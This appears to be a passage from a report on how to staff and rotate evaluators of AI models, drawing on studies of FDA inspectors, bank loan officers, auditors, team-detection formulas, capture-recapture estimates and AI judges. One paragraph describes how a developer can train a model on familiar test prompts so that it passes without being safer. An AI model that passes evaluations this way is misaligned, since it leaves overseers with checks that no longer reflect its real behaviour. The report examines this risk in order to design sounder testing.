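Ball, Siemsen and Shah made this comparison for investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017). INFORMS, the society that published the study, puts the sample at 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years in its announcement, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the same person's second visit and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results predicted recalls well on a first visit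 and became unreliable as the investigator got to know the plant.

The number for third visits is the less reliable of the two because the data included only 171 of them, compared with 1,285 second visits, according to the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*. The FDA might also have sent the same people back to the most troubled plants, which would make returning investigators look bad. But the researchers found that a plant's recent recalls didn't predict whether its next investigator had inspected it before.

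The appendix also reports that recall risk rose by about 22% each time an investigator visited the same plant twice in a row, but fell by about 40% when an investigator returned after someone else had inspected it. The second estimate is based on 423 returns, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the direction is clear. Familiarity with a plant seems to be useful if another person has inspected it in the meantime.

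An investigator who becomes close to managers doesn't necessarily hide anything. Returning investigators were about as likely as first-time visitors to give the most serious verdict, though the estimate is rough. Siemsen suggested that managers who get used to an investigator may relax their standards. They might, for instance, learn which records the investigator always asks for and neglect the rest.

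Ball and colleagues estimated that barring inspectors from inspecting the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel costs. They based the estimate on past records, and the FDA hadn't tried the rule.

An AI developer can get used to its testers too. If the same team sends similar prompts before every release, the developer can train the next model to handle those prompts, on purpose or by accident, and the model will pass without being any safer on other prompts. Replacing the model doesn't solve this, because the developer still has the old prompts. A new tester would be harder to predict. AI testing has nothing like the FDA's recall records, which let researchers find out years later which inspectors had missed something.

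### Loan officers who expect a successor

An organisation can also influence what people report by telling them that someone else will soon take over their work. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was to move loan officers to different borrowers after three years. Their data cover 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms.

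Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. This gave officers a reason to hide bad news, because a firm in trouble might mean that their recommendation had been unwise. During the first two years of a relationship, the ratings grew more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same firm. By the end of the second year, they were almost useless for telling safe firms from slightly riskier ones. After allowing for other banks' opinions, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1.

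At the end of the third year, with a change of officer approaching, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. The officers evidently knew which firms were in difficulty and had started to admit it. The ratings improved in the same way when the officer ended up keeping the firm, so the prospect of a successor was enough. A computer program that rated the same firms from their accounts showed no such pattern, so the firms themselves had probably not changed.

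The officers had good reason to report bad news before they left. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later had about 15% fewer firms to manage, but the damage to that officer's career was two to four times as large if the successor exposed the problem instead. On those figures, an officer who cared only about career should downgrade the firm once the chance of exposure passes a threshold between a quarter and a half. Newly assigned officers were not penalized for reporting bad news in their first six months, since nobody could blame them for it.

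The oldest quarter of officers didn't change their ratings when rotation approached. Hertzberg and colleagues think this is because their reputations were already settled. A long career may therefore make a person less afraid to report problems, even if a long relationship with one client makes reporting harder.

Rotation can make performance worse at banks as well. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that a successor can expose hidden problems only if the bank can check the facts. Much of what loan officers know is soft information, such as an impression that a borrower is honest. If a loan goes bad after a change of officer, the bank can't tell which officer was at fault, so both have less reason to make an effort.

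The closest match in AI is an employee who helped to train or approve a model and then has to judge how safe it is. An outside tester is in a milder version of the same position, because a tester who passed a model last year may be reluctant to report a flaw this year that was obviously there all along. The prospect of a successor should reduce this reluctance, provided that the successor can see what the tester saw. A new loan officer can still examine the same borrower, but a new tester may be unable to examine the old model because the developer has withdrawn it. Saved conversations and continued access to old versions would make a successor more likely to discover an unreported flaw. A successor can't easily check soft information, such as the feeling OpenAI's testers had that GPT-4o was slightly off.

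### New auditors and company accounts

The main evidence against rotation comes from financial auditing. Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent financial reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that weren't. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and they found no evidence that it was more likely when the firm had served the client for a long time. This fits the argument that new auditors don't yet know the client well enough to spot problems, and that forcing companies to change auditors could do harm.

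But cause and effect may run the other way. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) points out that companies with bad accounts tend to quarrel with their auditors and replace them. New auditors would then have more than their share of dishonest clients, even if they were just as good as long-serving auditors at catching them.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, similarly found that audit partners, who lead audits, sometimes had short relationships with companies because of problems with the accounts or the audit. US rules require a company's lead partner to step down after five years, but about 38% of the changes in the study happened earlier. Early changes with no ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion, were more common when a company had to correct its published accounts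 or when the regulator had found fault with the audit.

Singer and Zhang tried to avoid the problem by studying accounting errors that had already begun. They recorded how long the audit firm had served the client when each error started, then counted the annual reports that contained the error before it was corrected. Errors lasted about 9% less time under recently appointed auditors than under those of medium tenure, and about 6% longer under long-serving ones. Each extra year of tenure added about 2% to an error's duration during the first ten years, with no clear effect after that.

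Singer and Zhang also used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were sound. Errors that had begun at those clients in 2000 or 2001 ended sooner than errors that began at the same time in comparable companies that kept their auditor. This is good evidence for a fresh look, but Andersen had fallen because of its work for Enron, a company notorious for accounting fraud, so the new auditors had a special reason to check everything. Singer and Zhang could also study only errors that someone eventually found.

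Changing the partner while keeping the audit firm is a milder form of rotation, and its results vary. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) measured audit quality in China by the corrections auditors required before a company published its accounts. Quality was higher in the years immediately around a compulsory change of partner. If the departing partner expects a successor to check the work, some of that improvement should come before the change, as it did at the Argentine bank.

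In the United States, by contrast, Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) found in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* that financial reports were of lower quality in a new partner's first two years than in the previous partner's last two. The drop seemed larger in audit offices that didn't specialise in the client's industry.

Gipper and colleagues studied a much larger sample, over 17,900 yearly audits between 2008 and 2014, and on most measures found that audit quality neither fell over a partner's five years nor rose after a new partner took over. New partners and their teams worked longer hours in the first year, which may have made up for what they didn't know about the client. Five years may also be too short for a partner's relationship with a client to harm quality much.

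Larger changes had clearer effects, some good and some bad. Companies that switched to a new audit firm were more likely to be told that their financial controls had a serious weakness, which suggests that the new auditors noticed problems their predecessors had missed. But the regulator was more likely to find faults in a new firm's work than in an incumbent's.

Rotation would lose less knowledge of the client in AI testing than in auditing, because even a tester who stays with a developer has to get to know each new model, whereas knowledge of last year's accounts remains useful to an auditor who stays. A tester who stays does keep other knowledge, such as how the developer trains its models and which of its internal tests have given misleading results. Audit firms seem to allow extra time in the first year with a client, and it would be sensible to do the same for AI testers.

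### Changing the client and keeping the subject

"Rotation" can mean moving an inspector to a different site or to a different speciality. Almost everything above concerns changes of site. An FDA investigator who never sees the same plant twice still inspects medical devices every week, and an audit partner who hands over a bank can take on another.

The studies that measured both experience in the job and familiarity with a site suggest moving people to new sites while keeping them in the same speciality. In the factory audits, auditors with more years of service reported more violations, while those who had visited the same factory before reported fewer. In most versions of the FDA study's analysis, an investigator's experience at other plants made almost no difference to recall risk. In the version that compared investigators with their own earlier records, each inspection at another plant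 was associated with a risk about 1% lower. New audit partners had trouble outside their office's specialities, which also supports this approach. None of these researchers moved people between specialities, so there is no direct measure of what an organisation would lose by turning a toy-factory auditor into an inspector of heart valves, though some loss is likely.

Applying this to AI requires deciding whether the site is the model or the company that makes it. The model changes every few months whether or not testers rotate, but the company's staff, habits and previous reports from the same tester remain. A biologist testing a fifth model from the same developer faces a largely new system but has an old relationship with the people who built it.

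Testing a new model may therefore correct some of the biologist's habits, such as relying on an attack that no longer works, but it won't reduce the biologist's closeness to the company. If that closeness is the concern, the biologist should keep testing for biological risks but move to another company's models. The subject knowledge would still apply, and much of the attack skill probably would too.

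Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist who rotates between them will soon return to the first. Evidence on returning after a gap was encouraging at the FDA but less so for audit partners. Many countries make partners stay away from a former client for some years before returning. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that partners who did return tended to treat the client more favourably than other partners did. Clients were also more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had just demanded large corrections to their accounts.

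The difference may arise because the FDA chooses its own investigators, whereas a company can press its audit firm to bring back someone more accommodating. The same could happen if AI developers had a say in which of their former testers came back.

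## Combining evaluators, human and automated

An organisation that can afford four testers can hire specialists, generalists or a mix, and add AI models that test all night. The four best individual testers won't necessarily make the best team, because they may find the same failures, and a second report of the same failure adds nothing.

The evidence on AI judges and on disagreement between AI models comes from AI evaluation. The rest comes from interface design, software inspection and mathematical models of group problem solving.

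Write p₁ for the first tester's detection probability for a given failure, p₂ for the second tester's, and so on. The team misses the failure only if everybody misses it. If the testers' results are independent,

P(team finds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The imaginary physician had just under an 8% chance of finding a wrong children's dose. Four such physicians together would have a 27% chance.

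### An invented team of four

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 failures. Sixty are general, such as revealing a user's address, and 40 are subject-specific, such as giving a wrong dose. In one pass, a specialist finds 20% of the general failures and 50% of the subject-specific ones. A generalist skilled at attacking chatbots finds 35% of the general failures and 2% of the subject-specific ones.

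Three specialists and one generalist will all miss a given general failure with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.65, or 33%, so they find 40 of the 60. They will all miss a given subject-specific failure with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.98, or 12%, so they find 35 of those, for a total of 75. The middle column of the table gives the totals for this chatbot, and the other two give them for different mixes of failures.

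| Team | 90 general, 10 subject-specific | 60 general, 40 subject-specific | 20 general, 80 subject-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 63 | 73 | 87 |
| Three specialists, one generalist | 69 | 75 | 84 |
| Two of each | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| One specialist, three generalists | 76 | 68 | 58 |
| Four generalists | 75 | 52 | 23 |

In the middle column, the top three teams are so close that small changes to the invented numbers could reorder them. A generalist is still worth including, even though one working alone finds only 22 failures and a specialist finds 32. Three specialists have already found most of the subject-specific failures, so a fourth would add about nine new ones, while a generalist would add about eleven.

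With these detection rates, replacing one of four specialists with a generalist increases the number of failures found once general failures exceed about 44% of the total. Nobody knows the mix before testing starts, which is an argument for a team of two specialists and two generalists. That team is never the best in the table, but it finds between 73 and 75 failures whatever the mix is.

The table also counts every failure equally. If each subject-specific failure in the middle column did twice as much harm as a general one, four specialists would do about as well as three specialists and a generalist.

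### Blind spots that testers share

The formula assumes that when one tester misses a failure, the next tester is no more likely to miss it. That assumption is wrong if the same specialist makes all four passes. At worst, the specialist finds the same 32 failures every time, whereas four independent specialists would have found 73.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because what each pass finds depends partly on luck. Suppose this specialist can find only 40% of the general failures, with a 50% chance of finding each of them on any pass, and 62.5% of the subject-specific failures, with an 80% chance for each. One pass would still find 32 failures, but four passes would find only 47.

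Different people can also share a blind spot. Suppose four testers all work from the same ready-made list, like the team that Ren and colleagues heard about. There is a 50% chance that the list covers children's doses, and each tester has a 40% chance of finding the error if it does. Each tester then has a 20% chance overall, and the formula gives a 59% chance that at least one of the four finds the error. The real chance is 44%, because half the time the list leaves the topic out and they all miss the error. For the same reason, adding more testers could never raise the chance above 50%.

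*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes this problem in an AI agent system in everyday use. The team running the system reviewed its first 15 incidents to see whether the team's audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught the fault. The audit would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, the fault belonged to a category the audit had never included, so checking the existing categories more carefully wouldn't have helped. The checks the team added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the incidents. This is one team assessing its own work on one system, but it illustrates how checks that catch repeats of old failures can give little warning of new ones.

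### Novices and specialists on a telephone bank

Interface designers have measured how many more problems a team finds as it adds members. In a heuristic evaluation, several people separately inspect a design and list the places where it breaks accepted principles of usability. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which individuals were mostly bad at this, catching between 20% and 51% of the problems. Pooling several people's lists worked much better.

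Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, compared three kinds of evaluator on the same printed exchange between a customer and a telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. The customer selects two accounts, enters an amount, confirms the transfer, and only then hears "You do not have access to use this function."

The novices were 31 computer science students with no training in usability. The 19 usability specialists knew about interfaces in general, and the 14 "double specialists" also knew about telephone systems. The usability specialists most closely resemble skilled generalists in AI testing, and the double specialists most closely resemble physicians who have also learned to test chatbots. The last column of the table applies the team formula to each group's average.

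| Evaluators | One person, on average | Group size | Found by the group | Formula using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% | 5 | 51% | 71% |
| Usability specialists | 41% | 3 | 74% | 79% |
| Usability specialists | 41% | 5 | 87% | 93% |
| Double specialists | 60% | 2 | 81% | 84% |
| Double specialists | 60% | 3 | 90% | 94% |

Two double specialists found more than three ordinary ones, and it took 14 novices to get past 75%.

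The formula overestimates every group, and the novices most of all, because it uses an average detection rate, and some problems are much easier to notice than others. More than half of the novices noticed each of the three worst problems, such as the late error message. Only 3% noticed that the menu gave the number to press before saying what it was for, and none noticed that the system used "press" and "enter" for the same action. A fifth novice therefore mostly reports problems that the first four already found. If the formula uses each problem's own detection rate instead of the average, it gives 49% for five novices, close to the 51% that Nielsen reported.

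Most of the double specialists' advantage from subject knowledge was on five problems that matter mainly on a telephone, where a caller has to remember what a voice has just said. One was the order of the menu, which 71% of the double specialists caught, compared with 11% of the ordinary usability specialists. The two groups were nearly even on whether the error message was precise enough, at 64% and 63%.

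Nielsen's results, however, give no reason to mix the two groups. The double specialists did at least as well as the other group on 14 of the 16 problems and were only a few points behind on the other two. The generalist in the invented example improved the team by being better at something. An organisation that can find physicians who are also excellent jailbreakers may not need anyone else, but such people are rare.

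Nielsen didn't test people who knew telephone systems but not usability, the equivalent of a physician on a first day of testing. The definition of a specialist covered people with a graduate degree, several years in the job, or both, so the study can't separate the effects of training from those of tenure. The list of 16 problems includes only those that somebody found, and Nielsen's own first list had missed six of them.

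Even among the double specialists, only 21% pointed out that the error message didn't tell customers how to fix the problem. Across six interfaces, Nielsen found that missing elements were harder to spot than other problems when evaluators read a design on paper, but slightly easier when they used a working system. Evaluators using the system probably got stuck when they needed the missing element, while those reading the paper design just turned the page. AI testers might likewise notice more omissions by trying to act on a chatbot's advice than by reading transcripts.

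### Estimating what everybody missed

Evaluators can use the overlap between testers' findings to estimate roughly how many failures remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some deer, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, explain how this works for people inspecting software documents. If one inspector finds n₁ defects, another finds n₂, and m defects appear on both lists, the estimated total is

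N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one tester finds 30 failures in a chatbot and another finds 24, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together they have found 42 different failures, so about 18 remain to be found.

The simple formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. The invented chatbot, which has 100 failures (60 general and 40 subject-specific), shows how far off the formula's estimates can be. These are the estimates from each pair's average results.

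| Pair of testers | Failures found by each | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 32 and 32 | 12.4 | 83 |
| Two generalists | 21.8 and 21.8 | 7.4 | 65 |
| One of each | 32 and 21.8 | 4.6 | 152 |

Two people with the same strengths keep finding the same failures, so they seem to have found nearly all of them. The two generalists' estimate leaves out most of the subject-specific failures. A specialist and a generalist overlap so little that their estimate makes the chatbot look much worse than it is. Estimating each kind of failure separately would give the right totals on average. But the mixed pair would share, on average, less than one subject-specific failure, and the formula doesn't work when the overlap is zero.

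A shared list of topics causes the same problem. If two testers work from one list and find the same 30 failures, the estimated total is 30, no matter how many failures are outside the list.

According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), capture-recapture was first applied to software inspection in 1992. Briand and colleagues were the first to check its estimates against real software documents with a known number of defects. They used records of professionals at NASA inspecting requirements documents, one of which described a cash machine and had 29 defects in 17 pages. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors, and no version of the method was accurate enough with that few.

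For four or more inspectors, they recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It treats defects that only one inspector found as a sign that everyone missed others. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of different defects found, plus (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k inspectors found. If four testers find 70 different failures, and 24 of those were found by only one tester, the estimate is 70 + ¾ × 24 = 88.

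An organisation can also plant failures and count how many its testers find. Harlan Mills proposed this for software before anyone compared inspectors' lists. If testers find 40 of 50 planted failures, they may have found about 80% of the real ones too. But critics have pointed out that planted defects tend to be much easier to find than natural ones, which would make the testers look more thorough than they are.

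AI systems add two difficulties. If the developer updates the model between the first tester's pass and the second's, they are no longer searching the same set of failures. Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same failure, which can be hard with free-form conversations.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper limit on the chance that the next session with a system will reveal a kind of failure testers haven't yet seen, rather than counting the failures that remain. It compares its method with Good-Turing estimation, which puts that chance at roughly the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions produced 30 failure types that each appeared once, the next session would have about a 3% chance of producing a new type.

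The new method gives a limit that stays valid even if testers check it after every session and stop when they like the result. It uses an AI model to group failures that need the same remedy, and the limit also held under other definitions of a new failure. A Good-Turing estimate assumes that the test sessions resemble future ones. If no tester plays a parent, an organisation can learn little from a low estimate about how the chatbot will treat parents.

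### Can a random group beat the best individuals?

People who argue for varied teams often cite a mathematical result from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The two researchers simulated a search for high values on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a list of three different step lengths from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 1, 4, 11 looked 1, 4 and 11 points ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a group, the next solver started where the last one had stopped.

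Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, and groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. The best solvers used similar step lengths, so they tended to get stuck at the same points. With groups of 20, the gap shrank to about one point.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which has four main conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
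- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can make progress.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

A large enough group of solvers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger draw.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem does little more than restate its conditions. Suppose there are six kinds of solver and someone picks 50 by rolling a die. The group will almost certainly include all six kinds, which by assumption always reach the best solution together. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and only the 50 best solvers are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one. By assumption that solver sometimes fails, and in this model 50 copies do no better than one. The first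 group's win therefore follows from the assumptions. Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, since nobody hires 50 people from six applicants.

Thompson also reran Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result, but disputes that diversity explains it. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the typical random group. Thompson attributes the result to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

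*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's criticisms but accepts that the point about randomness matters. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson. It changes the assumptions to make the comparison fairer, then proves an opposite theorem in which ability beats diversity.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, offer the most useful reply for anyone choosing testers. When they repeated the simulation, random groups beat groups of the best solvers in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They also note that some kinds of diverse group regularly beat random ones. But they deny that the best solvers were experts. Each point on the circle had a value unrelated to the others, so the best solvers on one circle were just the luckiest and did no better than anyone else on the next. When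 Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, ability began to carry over from one circle to another, and groups of the best solvers typically won.

In AI testing, whether to choose testers by ranking depends on how much of their skill carries over to the next model. If last year's best jailbreakers succeeded because of a quirk in last year's model, the top four in the rankings could all rely on the same outdated trick. The rankings deserve more trust if the testers' skill is general. The simulations can't show which is true, and *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

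Testing also differs from the circle because testers can search separately and pool their lists, but the team still has to accept what one member finds. *The more the merrier?* gave people two kinds of hard puzzle that just under a fifth of them could solve. Of those who failed, 88% accepted a correct solution when they saw it for one kind of puzzle, but only 36% did for the other.

If three people who hadn't found the answer voted independently on a colleague's correct solution, a majority would accept it 96% of the time for the first kind of puzzle but only 30% for the second. A successful jailbreak is probably like the first kind, since anyone can see that the model has complied. A missing medical question may be more like the second, and three generalists could outvote the one specialist who noticed it. Weighting experts by their past accuracy, as Cooke's method does, would help here.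 It would be safer still to list everything the evaluators raise and have another specialist check the list.

### AI judges and clinicians

Extra passes by automated testers are very cheap, and most of the red-teaming work that Feffer and colleagues reviewed was automated. But passes by one AI model with one set of instructions are unlikely to be independent. Thompson's 50 identical problem solvers are a fair first approximation to 50 runs of the same model, even though they are an absurd description of job applicants.

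An AI model may still be useful if it notices different things from the people on the team. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this for omissions in medical advice. They had three AI models use several scoring methods to judge whether chatbot answers to patients were complete, and compared the verdicts with clinicians' assessments. They used two datasets, one of 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health and the other of 1,281 conversations on more general topics.

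The judges were poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The chance that a judge would score a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one ranged from 49% to 66%, where 50% is no better than guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. A model with extra medical training did no better than the others.

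More detailed instructions and worked examples mostly changed how readily the judges objected. With one scoring method on the general conversations, they raised the share of incomplete answers that GPT-5 Mini flagged from 39% to 57%, but its ability to tell incomplete answers from complete ones fell from 64% to 58%. The effect was much like telling Ben or Cleo to flag anything doubtful. The instructions did help Llama 3.3, which improved from 53% to 63% on the same measure.

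Even when an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often cited different omissions. Their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of such cases, partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. In one case, a chatbot answered a question about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician marked the answer incomplete because it didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The AI judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and get help, and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia that could make lifting unsafe.

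Many of the judges' extra objections were of little value, even to a team looking for as many failures as possible. When a judge rejected an answer that the clinician had accepted, the reason in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the scoring method, was a gap that didn't matter much to the patient. When a judge passed an answer that the clinician had found incomplete, its explanation usually didn't mention the clinician's concern. A developer who used the judges' comments to rewrite answers could therefore add harmless detail and leave dangerous gaps in place.

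The different reasons also matter for capture-recapture. Suppose a clinician and an AI judge both reject the same 100 answers. Counting verdicts would give an overlap of 100, which would suggest that they found nearly everything. Counting only the cases where they named the same omission would give an overlap of about 25 and a much higher estimate of what they both missed.

These figures probably understate what AI judges can now do, since none of the three models was among the strongest available by late 2026. The measurements also relied on AI. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, decided whether each pair of reasons matched, after seeing a few examples that two of the researchers had labelled. For the general conversations, the "clinician" verdicts came from another AI model applying the clinicians' written criteria.

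### Sending disputed cases to experts

Even if AI judges can't replace specialists, they may still show them where to look. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months writing and revising a guide for labelling what tutors do, meeting every week to argue over difficult cases. The researchers had six AI models use the earliest version of that guide to label 6,595 remarks the experts had never seen, then looked for the remarks on which the models disagreed most.

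To measure disagreement, write p for the share of the n models that chose a particular label. The score is

D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(n),

where the sum covers all the labels that received a vote. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each picks a different label. With six models, a five-to-one split scores 0.25, an even split between two labels scores 0.39, and an even split between three scores 0.61.

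He and colleagues tried three ways of using the experts' time. Experts could edit an AI model's proposed changes to the guide, answer its questions about confusing cases, or label some of the disputed remarks and explain their labels. An AI model then used their input to revise the guide, and the six models labelled a new set of remarks with it.

Labelling and explaining worked best. With the resulting guide, the models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% for answering questions and 57.8% for the original guide, which had taken six months. The extra work took the experts only a few hours. Automated methods that revised the guide without expert input made it worse.

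This is encouraging, but it doesn't compare a few hours of expertise with six months of it, because the experts who explained the disputed cases already knew the task well. Some of what they wrote may have come from those months of weekly arguments. Even with the better guide, the models were wrong on about a third of the remarks. Labelling a tutor's remark is also a different job from noticing a dangerous dose, though both depend on distinctions that a specialist may find easier to apply than to write down in advance.

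He and colleagues used models from different companies because an early check suggested that agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the kind of expert it was told to imitate. Telling one model to act as a physician, a lawyer and a virologist may therefore produce three testers that miss much the same problems.

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models miss. If six models approve a reply that never asks whether the child has already had some medicine, D is 0 and the reply never reaches a specialist. AI judges have done poorly on medical omissions, which suggests that this could happen often. Specialists may also be unable to settle the disputed cases. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, specialists often disagreed about the texts that had most divided the AI models, so one specialist's ruling on such a case may be unreliable.

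It is still unclear how best to divide the work between people and machines. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) proposed a workshop to develop, among other things, ways of aligning automated red teaming with human expertise.

One inexpensive precaution is to have specialists read a random sample of the replies on which all the models agree. If they read 20 and find nothing wrong, as many as 14% of such replies could still plausibly contain an error. If they read 60 and find nothing, the figure falls to about 5%.

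## How institutes and companies staff the work

An organisation can lose a good mix of testers within two years because people resign, contracts run out and governments change. Pay and contract terms probably affect how long testers stay more than beliefs about the value of experience do. The information institutes and companies disclose about staffing is directly about AI testing, but it is mostly job adverts, press reports and interviews, and hardly any of it includes the number of failures testers found.

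### How exit rates determine tenure

Suppose a team of N testers loses a share r of them every year and replaces each one straight away. It then hires rN people a year. The team's size equals the number hired each year multiplied by their average stay, so the average stay is N/(rN), or 1/r years. If long-serving testers are as likely to leave as new ones, the share with more than two years' service is (1 − r)², and the share with more than five is (1 − r)⁵.

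The exit rates in the table are illustrations, not measurements of real teams.

| Yearly exit rate | Average stay | Over two years' service | Over five years' service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 81% | 59% |
| 20% | 5 years | 64% | 33% |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 49% | 17% |
| 50% | 2 years | 25% | 3% |

A growing team looks much less experienced than its exit rate suggests. If a share r of its people leave in a year and the team grows by a share g, the share with more than a year's service at the end is (1 − r)/(1 + g). A team that doubles in size (g = 1) and loses 10% of its people (r = 0.1) ends the year with 55% newcomers. A team of constant size would have to lose 55% of its people to have the same share of newcomers. Most AI evaluation teams are only a few years old, so their short average service may be due more to growth than to people leaving.

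No institute appears to publish the rate at which its testers leave. The closest figure is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US science agency that houses the American institute. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that more than 700 people left NIST in 2025 and that its workforce shrank by 17%. New recruits made up no more than 2% of the workforce at US science agencies that year, so between 17% and 19% of NIST's staff must have left. At that rate, staff in a team of constant size would stay between five and six years on average, and about two-thirds of them would have more than two years' service.

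But NIST lost hundreds of people in 2025 and hired very few. Nearly everyone who worked there at the end of the year had also been there at the start, so average length of service may have risen. An institute that stops hiring can therefore end up with very experienced testers but too few of them. The figure also covers everyone from physicists to administrators, in a year when the government was pushing federal employees to leave.

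The formula also assumes that good and bad testers are equally likely to leave. Suppose half of a team's recruits are excellent, but companies hire them away, so 40% of the excellent testers leave each year compared with 20% of the others. The excellent testers would stay for 2.5 years on average and the others for five, so only a third of the team would be excellent at any one time. If the weaker testers left faster instead, as weaker crowdworkers often did when Hata and colleagues set a high standard, most of the team would be good.

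### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, the advert for its director. The advert described the technical staff as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year.

To build that team, AISI partly bypassed the usual civil service hiring process. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024. It wanted to hire people who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. UK law lets the Commission exempt some appointments from open competition, and the Commission describes these exceptions as a way to get highly specialist skills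 "for a fixed period".

The Commission first let AISI recruit a small number of people this way, only for certain types of role and with both technical and behavioural interviews. It later expanded the scheme and extended it to other organisations. The Commission doesn't say how long the fixed period is or how many testers were hired under the scheme. People hired this way leave when their fixed period ends, unless they win a permanent job.

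The pay may also suit people who come for a few years. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI's technical staff receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. A hypothetical tester with a £60,000 base and a £60,000 allowance would earn the same salary as one with a £120,000 base, but the employer would pay about £17,400 a year into the pension instead of £34,800. Someone who expects to return to an AI company in two years will probably mind this less than someone planning a career in government.

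Some people at AISI are on secondments or consulting contracts. A secondee keeps a job elsewhere and normally returns to it, so secondment is a form of rotation that both employers have agreed to. Secondees can bring recent knowledge of how companies build models, but a secondee from a developer whose models AISI tests would have a reason to understate their faults.

Security vetting can make testers harder to replace. Not every role at AISI needs vetting, but the middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires more than ten. When a tester with high clearance resigns, the institute has to find a replacement from a much smaller pool.

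AISI divides its research into subjects that include chemical and biological misuse, cyber attacks, safeguards against misuse, and control, which concerns how to oversee AI systems that may not behave as intended. It keeps the same subjects as the models change, an arrangement that the evidence from factory and medical-device inspections favours. DSIT, the science ministry that then housed AISI, said in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, or roughly one a month since the institute's launch in late 2023. A cyber specialist who stayed for two years could have seen about two dozen of them, though probably nobody worked on every one.

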